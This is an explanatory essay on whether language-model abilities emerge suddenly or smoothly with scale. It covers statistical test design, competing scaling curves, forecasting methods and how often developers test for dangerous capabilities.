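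The table shows what the test can determine. "Usually" means at least 80 percent of the time. The last column refers to a single comparison. The worst case is a spread (standard deviation) of 40 points, which occurs when half the runs fail with scores near 10 and half succeed with scores near 90.

| Seeds per size | Spread between seeds | Smallest rise usually confirmed as a jump | Largest two-gap rise usually cleared |
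|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 points | 36 | 25 |
| 20 | 40 points | 72 | none |
| 60 | 40 points | 54 | 12 |
| 240 | 40 points | 42 | 21 |

With twenty seeds and the widest spread, the test would usually fail to rule out a jump even if the curve were completely flat. It could find a very large jump, but it would have little chance of supporting the smooth view. The researchers should calculate this chance before the main training runs, using the spread from a few trial runs of the smallest models.

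### One result of each kind

These are three invented outcomes, with sixty seeds at each size. The columns give average scores.

| Outcome | 10m | 19m | 37m | 72m | 139m | 268m | 518m | 1bn | Individual runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 11 | 13 | 14 | 17 | 66 | 78 | 85 | 90 | near 10 or near 90 |
| Ramp | 12 | 19 | 28 | 38 | 48 | 58 | 67 | 74 | one cluster, spread of 10 |
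| Split ramp | 12 | 19 | 28 | 38 | 48 | 58 | 67 | 74 | near 10 or near 90 |

In the Cliff outcome, the ability jumps, with the average rising by 49 points between 72 and 139 million parameters. The standard error of that rise is about 5.5 points, so its lower limit is about 35 points.

The largest two-gap rise in the Ramp is 20 points, with a standard error of 1.8. The upper limit is 23, so the researchers can reject a 30-point jump anywhere in the range.

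The Split ramp has the same averages, but its runs fall into two clusters, and the standard error grows to about 7 points. The upper limit for the largest two-gap rise is now 32, just above the margin, so the result is inconclusive. If the averages stayed the same with 240 seeds, the limit would fall to 26 and the researchers could rule out the jump in the expected score, but a plot of single runs would probably still contain an 80-point leap.

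More seeds won't resolve every inconclusive result. A real 40-point jump centred on 139 million parameters would show up as two 20-point rises, one on each side of that size. Neither rule would apply however many seeds the researchers used, so they would have to train models of sizes in between.

### Three rival curves

Knowing whether the curve is steep isn't enough to explain it or to show whether anyone could have predicted it. To test both, the researchers write down rival explanations in advance and hide the scores of the two largest model sizes until they have used each explanation to make a forecast.

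One rival is the explanation that Schaeffer and colleagues proposed, a single power law passed through the metric. For the carrying score it is

score(N) = 100 × exp(−(N / c)^α), with α negative

This has only two constants to fit. Each doubling in size reduces the loss by less than the one before, so the loss can't follow an S-shape, although the score can.

A second rival lets the power law change. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a curve made of power-law segments joined by smooth bends. With one bend, or "break", it is

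loss(N) = a + b × N^(−c₀) × (1 + (N / d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f)

Here a is the floor that the loss approaches, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ is its initial slope on logarithmic axes. The break comes at size d and changes the slope by c₁. The larger f is, the more gradual the bend. Each further break adds another bracketed factor with three new constants.

The curve is smooth for any f above zero, so despite its name it has no true break. It doesn't necessarily contain a jump either, because a tight bend into a slightly steeper slope would add very little to the score within a 1.93-fold range.

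The third rival is a mixture of failed and successful runs:

average score(N) = 10 + 80 × s(N)

where s(N) is the share of runs that succeed, for instance an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of N. On this account, individual runs don't get gradually better at carrying as models grow. More of them learn to do it.

### What the hidden scores can separate

The researchers forecast the Ramp's average scores by converting the six smallest models' averages to losses and fitting a single power law. The law predicts 66 and 72 for the two largest sizes, and the hidden scores are 67 and 74, so it passed a test it could have failed.

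The Split ramp has the same averages, so the single law makes the same forecasts and again seems to do well. A mixture fitted to the six smallest sizes predicts hidden averages of about 72 and 79. The hidden averages have standard errors of 4 to 5 points, so the researchers can't tell which forecast is better.

The scores of individual runs can decide between the single law and the mixture. If the single law describes every run and seeds vary by about 10 points, nearly all the billion-parameter models should score between 50 and 95. Under the mixture, about 52 of the sixty should score near 90 and 8 near 10. In the Split ramp, 48 score near 90 and 12 near 10, which is close to what the mixture predicts and almost impossible under the single law. A test therefore needs a prediction from each hypothesis for the spread of the runs as well as their average.

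Forecasts of the largest models can also make a poorly fitting law look roughly right. A single power law fitted to the six smallest sizes in the Cliff outcome predicts 80 and 87 for the hidden sizes, where the actual scores are 85 and 90. But it gives 42 at 72 million parameters, where the models scored 17. Its forecasts for the hidden sizes are fairly close because the jump is already over and scores are approaching their maximum.

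The remedy is to forecast the score at every size from the scores at smaller sizes, as well as hiding the largest. The single law predicts a score of 19 for the Cliff's fifth size from its four smallest, but the actual score is 66. For the Ramp's fifth size, it predicts 47, and the actual score is 48.

A forecast needs a range to be testable. If it predicts a score of 72 without one, a score of 60 can't show that it was wrong. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) observes that most existing methods for extrapolating scaling laws estimate only a single best curve.

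### Why a flexible curve can fit either story

The broken power law is harder to test because it has so many constants. With one break it has six, and hiding the two largest of the eight sizes leaves only six points to fit. A curve with six adjustable constants can pass close to almost any six points, so a good fit is hardly evidence for it. The Cliff's loss is nearly flat, then falls steeply, then falls more gently. Fitting that shape takes two breaks and nine constants, which is more than the total number of sizes. Training more seeds would locate each point more precisely but would not add points.

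Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough segments their curve can fit any smooth function of one variable. It could describe the Ramp with a gradual bend and the Cliff with tight ones. Someone could therefore cite the same fit to defend emergence, because it has breaks, or smooth scaling, because its formula is smooth.

Caballero and colleagues therefore judged the curve by its forecasts, fitting it to results at smaller scales and checking it against results at larger ones. They report that it gave the best forecast on 69 percent of image-classification tasks and 75 percent of language tasks. None of the four simpler curves they compared it with was best on more than 14 percent of either group. This is good evidence that the extra constants capture something real about scaling. It doesn't show that the scaling contains jumps, since the curve may forecast better because it fits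 a gentle bend.

The comparison also omits the most relevant alternative, Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation, which applies a power law to the loss and then converts the loss into a score. This can produce an S-shape. On the image tasks, the researchers fitted the simpler curves directly to the error rate, and the simplest of those curves can't produce that shape.

Researchers can make the broken law easier to test by fixing some constants beforehand. If the smallest models only guess, the initial slope is zero and the starting loss is −ln(0.1), or 2.3. If the floor is also zero, a curve with a single break has three constants left to fit. Researchers can then find every curve that fits acceptably and calculate the largest rise in each within a 1.93-fold range. If some curves contain a 30-point rise and others don't, even a close fit is inconclusive.

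### When a trend looks like a jump

Some researchers use change-point detection instead of comparing curves. These methods look for points where the level or trend of a series shifts. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (Manna, Snyder and Tabor, 2026) applied two of them to a language model during training, tracking how strongly it preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones in 67 categories.

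One of their methods, called CUSUM, splits the series at each possible point, compares the average before the split with the average after it, and reports the split with the largest difference. Consider the scores 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. A split after the third score gives averages of 20 and 60, a difference of 40 points, and every other split gives the same difference. The method always reports a change point, even in a series that climbs this evenly, and a little random noise determines where.

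Manna and colleagues' two methods placed changes at very different points in training. For one kind of question, CUSUM put the change at step 350 and the other method at step 9,750. For one class of verbs, CUSUM put it at step 30,000 and the other method at step 8,200, in a training run of 30,800 steps. CUSUM may tend to place changes near the ends of a series because an average of only a few points is noisy. The study's finding that many wrong preferences form early and persist doesn't depend on these locations, because it comes from comparing early and late averages.

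More sophisticated methods can make the same mistake. In *Wild binary segmentation for multiple change-point detection* (2014), wild binary segmentation found no change points in very flat trends but found false ones in more pronounced trends. In simulations reported in *Automating Data Monitoring* (2019), a set of traditional alarm rules, which assume that a series has no trend and that neighbouring values are independent, gave false alarms almost 100 percent of the time. A method that allowed for both trends and dependence gave them about 20 percent of the time, still above the usual standard of 5 percent.

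The null hypothesis has to be a smooth trend, because a flat line is false for almost any ability that improves with scale. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) includes a trend in its models and tests them on series that have a trend but no change point. It also allows for correlation between neighbouring values, which can produce runs that look like steps. Scores from saved copies of one training run are correlated in this way, while scores from separately trained models with different seeds largely avoid the problem.

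Even a well-designed method needs enough data points. *Guidance note on best statistical practices for TOAR analyses* (2023), a guide to analysing ozone measurements, recommends looking for changes in a trend only in sufficiently long series, and for no more than about one meaningful change per decade. Eight model sizes make a very short series. The researchers can check their method by generating scores from the fitted smooth curve, adding realistic noise, and counting how often the method reports a jump.

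### Searching until something jumps

A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate will produce many false jumps if researchers apply it to enough tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues raise this objection to the literature on emergent abilities. They count at least 220 tasks in BIG-bench, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. They put the number of combinations at around a million, although the figures they list multiply to only 88,000.

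The mistake hardly affects the argument. If every combination scaled smoothly and researchers tested them all, a 5 percent false-alarm rate would still produce about 4,400 false jumps. To keep the chance of even one false jump below 5 percent, they could divide the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests (a Bonferroni correction). A rise would then have to exceed the smooth prediction by about 4.9 standard errors instead of 1.6. With a million combinations, it would have to exceed it by 5.3.

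In practice the number of combinations is smaller, because many metrics suit only some tasks. Metrics applied to the same answers also tend to agree, so 40 metrics don't provide 40 independent chances of a false alarm. The correction is therefore stricter than necessary and may hide real jumps.

Searching through metrics can also make a real jump look smooth. Suppose each metric has a 10 percent chance of hiding the jump, independently of the others. Someone who tries 40 metrics then has a 98.5 percent chance of finding at least one that makes the curve look smooth. Reporting only that metric would be as misleading as reporting only the one with the steepest curve.

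A less demanding approach is to search existing results freely, pick a few abilities that seem to jump, and test those with new seeds and new questions. The correction then has to cover only those abilities and the gaps between the model sizes tested. This would show whether those abilities jump but not how common jumps are, because the researchers didn't pick them at random. To estimate that, they would have to draw tasks at random.

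### Two protocols from 2026

In *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, Alpay and Alakkad (2026) propose rescoring a benchmark with a continuous metric, fitting a curve to the models below the apparent jump, and predicting the model size at which the original score will jump. A discontinuity in the continuous metric would count against the explanation that the jump comes from the choice of metric.

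The protocol requires its users to make a forecast and specifies what would refute it. But finite data can't distinguish a discontinuity from a steep slope, so no result could strictly meet that condition. Defining refutation as a jump of at least a set size within a stated range would solve this. The protocol also doesn't specify the number of seeds or the required statistical power, and it offers several continuous metrics without a rule for which to use if they disagree. Its forecast comes from an upper bound on how far a model can be from perfect confidence. The bound gives a model size by which the score must have jumped, so a jump at a smaller size wouldn't contradict it.

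Alpay and Alakkad also tested nine language models from five companies on small mathematical problems. On one group of six problems, eight models got none completely right and the ninth got all six. Alpay and Alakkad attribute the apparent jump to the metric and say that a graded score, which gives credit for half-right answers, rose gradually. But by their own figures, the eight weaker models earned at most 1 point out of 6 on the graded score and the ninth earned all 6, which is nearly as abrupt as a rise from 0 to 6.

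This experiment doesn't establish a real jump either. The models differ in design and training as well as size, and the table orders them by score, so the curve was bound to rise. The paper describes the experiment as deliberately small and doesn't offer it as evidence for its theorems.

*From Approximation to Emergence* proposes a broader set of checks: using a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, removing worked examples, and looking for internal changes that precede the visible jump. To show that a mechanism produces the ability, researchers should test whether removing the mechanism eliminates the ability and restoring the mechanism brings it back. The book also separates model scale from a task condition such as difficulty, which would give researchers the two independent quantities that finite-size scaling needs.

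Once someone has found a jump, these checks go further than the carrying experiment in explaining it. They are much less useful for showing that there is no jump, because the book gives neither a margin below which a rise counts as smooth nor a number of seeds. Requiring a claim to pass every check also makes real jumps easier to miss. A real jump with an 80 percent chance of passing each of four independent checks will pass all four only 41 percent of the time. A failed check should therefore not count as evidence of smooth scaling unless researchers know how often a real jump would fail it.

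### Which parts are affordable only for small models?

Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text. If the text grows in proportion to the parameters, a model twice as large takes about four times as much computation. The 480 runs would then take about as much computation as 82 runs of the billion-parameter model, and the two largest sizes would use 93 percent of it. Using twenty seeds instead of sixty at those two sizes would save more than half the computation, but it would weaken the test at the sizes where the forecasts are checked.

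On the same assumptions, training a single model the size of the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would take about 370 times as much compute as the entire experiment. Training sixty seeds at that size is infeasible, as is training a series of closely spaced sizes leading up to it. Restarting a finished model with many seeds, as in the Qwen experiments, takes less compute but provides less evidence about models trained from scratch.

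Several parts of the design are inexpensive at any model size. A developer can set the ability, the metric and the margin before training, write enough questions to measure low success rates, and publish a forecast with a range. It can also save all the model's answers and their probabilities so that others can rescore them. But a single large run won't show whether another seed would have succeeded where this one failed. The developer would have to estimate the variation between seeds from smaller models and assume it is similar at the larger size.

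## What does a smooth record say about the next, larger model?

The carrying experiment could rule out a jump between the smallest and largest models the researchers trained. Developers and regulators usually worry more about a larger model that nobody has trained yet. Estimating that model's score means extrapolating beyond the tested range, which needs stronger assumptions than interpolating within it.

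### Inside the tested range and beyond it

The earlier family of five models, each twice the size of the one before, scored 10, 14, 19, 23 and 28. If expected scores never fall as size increases, any jump between neighbouring sizes was at most 5 points, apart from sampling error. For a model twice as large as the biggest, the same assumption allows any score from 28 to 100. That includes a jump of 72 points, and the small rises so far don't lower that limit.

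The earlier rises are informative only if the next doubling resembles the previous ones. Suppose every doubling has the same unknown chance of containing a jump, and a forecaster starts out treating all values of that chance as equally likely. After n doublings without a jump, the probability of one in the next doubling is 1/(n + 2). That probability is 17 percent after four doublings and 5 percent after eighteen. The GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues queried in 2023 spanned only about nine doublings.

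Even that modest reassurance doesn't apply to an ability that is still near zero. If larger models will eventually master it, the whole rise is still to come, and a long flat record is little help in predicting how steep it will be.

### Tasks with many steps

Smooth improvement can also be hard to foresee. In a post on Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises quickly from almost zero to near certainty. The sudden change doesn't appear if we measure height instead of success.

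Barak accepts that many published jumps disappear in the same way, but he doesn't conclude that all emergent abilities are a mirage. Reasoning tasks often require a chain of steps, and one mistake can make every later step wrong. In the invented example below, a family of models attempts a task with 50 independent steps, and each doubling in model size halves the loss on a step.

| Relative size | One step right | All 50 steps right |
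|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 94.9% | 7% |
| 8 | 97.4% | 27% |
| 16 | 98.7% | 52% |
| 32 | 99.3% | 72% |

As relative size grows from 4 to 32, reliability on a single step improves by less than 5 points, while success on the whole task rises by 65 points. The arithmetic is the same as for exact match over several tokens, and again no doubling adds more than 25 points. If each doubling cut the loss on a step to a quarter instead of a half, the score could rise by 47 points in one doubling.

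The steps of a task may be unknown, unlike the tokens of an answer. A researcher who could list all 50 steps would measure per-step success rates of 81 and 90 percent in the two smallest models and could forecast the rest of the table. With only final scores, the researcher would probably record zero for both models. Barak concludes that even a perfect forecast of a model's loss might not reveal which tasks the model will solve that one trained with a tenth of the computation can't.

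Real steps are rarely independent, and a model may notice its own mistakes. If a model has a 95 percent chance of getting each of 50 independent steps right, it completes all of them 8 percent of the time. If it also catches and repairs half its errors, that rises to 28 percent. Forecasters therefore need to predict how well a model will correct its errors as well as how often it will make them.

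### Why test scores are hard to forecast

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who wrote the 2023 mirage paper, later worked with colleagues to investigate why test scores are less predictable than loss. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) evaluated five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated how strongly the score on each question correlated with training computation.

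On ARC Challenge, a science test, the correlation between computation and the log-probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. Dividing the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the listed options, as multiple-choice scoring requires, reduced that share to about 40 percent. Converting the result to a Brier score made little difference, and converting it to accuracy weakened the correlations further.

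The difficulty comes from the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 40 percent. It picks the right answer if it divides the other 60 percent evenly among the wrong options, but not if it puts all 60 percent on one of them. The researchers found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together, but that for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

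A continuous metric can therefore remove a jump without making the score predictable. But the evidence for this comes from correlations on single questions, not from errors in actual forecasts. Scores on a whole benchmark may change more regularly than scores on its individual questions, although the researchers argue that shifts among the wrong options don't simply average out.

Whole benchmarks are often irregular too. Lourie and colleagues found a close fit to a simple trend on only 18 of 46 tasks, and the results depended on the experimental setup. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets seemed to produce better models. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one set of models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. A trend was clearer in another set with a wider range. The researchers describe scaling laws for such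 tasks as unreliable under current practice but say better techniques may fix this.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It reports that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in training computation on several popular benchmarks when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed. Other researchers class its method among those that use only models already scoring above chance, so it doesn't address abilities that have yet to appear.

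Changes in training data add another difficulty. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which loss corresponded closely to capability, even across architectures, as long as the training data stayed the same. A developer's next model may well have both more parameters and new training data.

### Forecasting a rise before it starts

When every available model scores near zero or at chance, there is no trend to extrapolate. Two groups addressed this problem by making the task easier for small models.

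Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave models further training on examples of a single task. They used saved copies of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four benchmarks, the 3-billion-parameter copies had trivial scores, while the larger models eventually rose above that level. Fine-tuning made the rise begin in weaker models, and more examples moved it further. The researchers fitted this shift with

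E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C

where E is the loss at which the rise begins, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, a and C are constants. Extending the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

Using only the 3-billion-parameter copies, they predicted the starting loss to within 0.1 on all four benchmarks. That tolerance is fairly wide, because under the law Kaplan and colleagues fitted, lowering a loss of 2 by 0.1 takes about twice as many parameters. They then left out the better copies to see how early a forecast could succeed. Forecasts succeeded with about a quarter of the necessary training computation on MMLU and GSM8K, but needed about half on the other two benchmarks.

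This method forecasts where a rise begins but not how steep it will be, so a sudden jump and a gradual climb that start at the same loss would get the same forecast. The researchers also predicted that LLaMA 2 models would start to succeed on APPS, a set of hard programming problems, at around 325 billion parameters. They couldn't check this prediction because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion.

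A longer-range success came in November 2026 from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They gave models varying amounts of help, for example by showing the first part of a worked solution or by hiding some of its words. In another version, they blended the model's preferences for the next token with those of a stronger model that had the solution. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that scored near zero without it. The researchers fitted one formula to all the results:

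accuracy(C, H) = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of training computation or parameter count, and H is the amount of help. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, F is a floor, L and A set the curve's lower and upper limits, and the βs are constants. Setting H to zero gives a forecast for the original test. The formula assumes that, above the floor, help can replace scale at a fixed rate.

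The main test used Delphi, a series of models with twelve levels of training computation. On GSM8K, models with less than a tenth of the largest model's computation scored between 0.5 and 2 percent without hints, while the largest scored 25.9 percent. A formula that used results with hints, fitted to models with at most a thousandth of the largest model's computation, predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points. An S-curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints was 13 points too low, and adding models with up to a tenth of the largest model's computation reduced the error only to 12 points. Across several model families and benchmarks, using results with hints cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

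This is good evidence that models with flat scores can contain information about a later rise. It also has several limits:

- The largest Delphi model had only one seed. Where the researchers had trained extra seeds of the smaller models, the extra runs mattered a great deal. Using one seed per level raised the average error from 3.3 to 10.2 points.
- The researchers chose the formula after looking at results across the full range of models, so the forecasts had some benefit of hindsight.
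- The headline figures leave out cases in which every model scored zero without help. They therefore don't show how often the method predicts a rise that never comes.
- Masking and truncation require a worked solution to every problem, which may not exist for a skill that nobody has mastered.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) forecasts when an ability will appear during a training run, not whether a larger model will have it. In 18 of the study's runs, missing data or a changed architecture prevented the model from learning the ability. The forecasting method gave no false alarms in these runs, but with only 18, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 15 percent.

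Other forecasts use abilities that can already be measured. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, 2026) measured how closely a model's next-token predictions matched solutions written by an expert. They used the first 80,000 steps of one training run to forecast accuracy on ten benchmarks at step 1.4 million. Their forecasts were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts based on loss and 5.5 for forecasts based on computation. However, their method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks, and nobody has yet shown that it works across model sizes.

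*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to extend models' past accuracy curves. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard S-curve. A low average can hide large errors on a few tasks. If the error were 50 points on two tasks and half a point on each of the other 64, the average would still be 2 points.

### Smooth trends over time

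Many charts of AI progress plot the best available models over time. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability index. Leading models' scores on this index have risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year.

Over part of that period, scores rose steeply on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests whether a model can work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments. According to ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, the best score was 0.5 percent in March 2026 and 62.7 percent in September, in tests run with software meant to compare models on equal terms.

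The two records are compatible. In six months, the index would rise by about 7 points. If each point multiplied a model's odds of success on ARC-AGI-3 by 2.3, 7 points would raise the score from 0.5 percent to about 63 percent. A steady index therefore doesn't imply steady progress on any particular test, because averaging can hide jumps. But the rise on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't establish that capability jumps with scale, because the models differed in more than size.

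Calendar time is a poor substitute for scale. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better software cuts the computation needed for a given capability about sixfold each year, so a trend over time combines the effects of better software and larger training runs. Release timing can also make a steady gain with scale look like a jump. If a score rises by 10 points with each doubling in model size, a developer that releases a model eight times as large as its last one will add 30 points in a day.

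The index also shows how a smooth trend can mislead. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. A forecast that extended the earlier trend for two years would have been about 14 points too low, roughly a year's progress at the new pace. The speed-up coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Non-reasoning models have improved by only 6 points a year since September 2024. The change in training methods probably altered the trend more than scale did.

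Small jumps could also go unnoticed. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 on Epoch's index in September 2024, with a 90 percent interval from 133.0 to 138.0. Three months later, o1 scored 142.7, with an interval from 140.9 to 143.7. The 6-point rise is larger than the 4 points expected from the trend, but the uncertainty is too large to tell whether the pace changed. According to Globaia, a site that charts the index, Epoch also recalculates all the scores when it adds models or benchmarks, so earlier scores can shift by a few points.

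METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a different measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI found that growth in the time horizon also sped up in October 2024, by 40 percent. In May 2026, METR called estimates above 16 hours unreliable because few of its tasks are that long.

Suppose a test has only five tasks longer than 16 hours and a model completes four of them. Its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from 28 to 99 percent. A much more capable model might complete all five, but a one-task difference could also be luck. So if the horizon shows no break above 16 hours, that may be because the test can't detect one.

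### How often should developers check?

A developer that trains ever larger models has to decide how much to scale up between tests for dangerous abilities. Developers' early safety frameworks set this interval in terms of effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework called for tests at every twofold increase, Anthropic's 2023 policy specified fourfold, and Google DeepMind's first framework, published in 2024, aimed for sixfold. All three companies have since revised these documents, so the numbers are not a guide to current policy.

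Choosing any such interval means assuming a limit on how much an ability can grow between tests. Suppose a model that scores 50 on some test would be dangerous, and the developer stops to add safeguards once a model reaches 20. Suppose also that parameters and training text grow in proportion, and that each doubling of parameters halves the loss on the task. The table shows how high the next tested model could score if the last one scored just below 20.

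| Growth in computation between tests | Growth in parameters | Highest score at the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 32 |
| 4 times | 2 times | 45 |
| 6 times | 2.4 times | 52 |

Testing at either of the first two intervals would catch this ability in time. The third interval would be slightly too long, but the developer could fix that by lowering the alarm from 20 to 15. These results depend on how quickly the loss falls. If each doubling of parameters cut the loss to a quarter, scores could rise from 20 to 67 within the fourfold interval. Estimating the rate from smaller models' scores would be an extrapolation, and those scores might be too close to zero to give a rate at all.

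Developers can also test saved copies during training, as Anthropic's 2023 policy required each time the computation used had grown fourfold. This catches some jumps before training ends, but a jump between two saved copies would go unnoticed until the later one was tested.

Computation is also an incomplete guide to when tests are due. A finished model can gain abilities through fine-tuning or better tools, so the Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks also called for tests every three months. A developer that estimates effective compute from the loss on ordinary text may miss gains from reinforcement learning, which can improve reasoning without lowering that loss.

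The chance of missing a jump also grows with the number of abilities being monitored. Suppose a developer monitors 20 dangerous abilities, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of jumping past its alarm and into the dangerous range between tests. There is a 33 percent chance that at least one will do so, even though a smooth forecast would be right about each ability 98 percent of the time.
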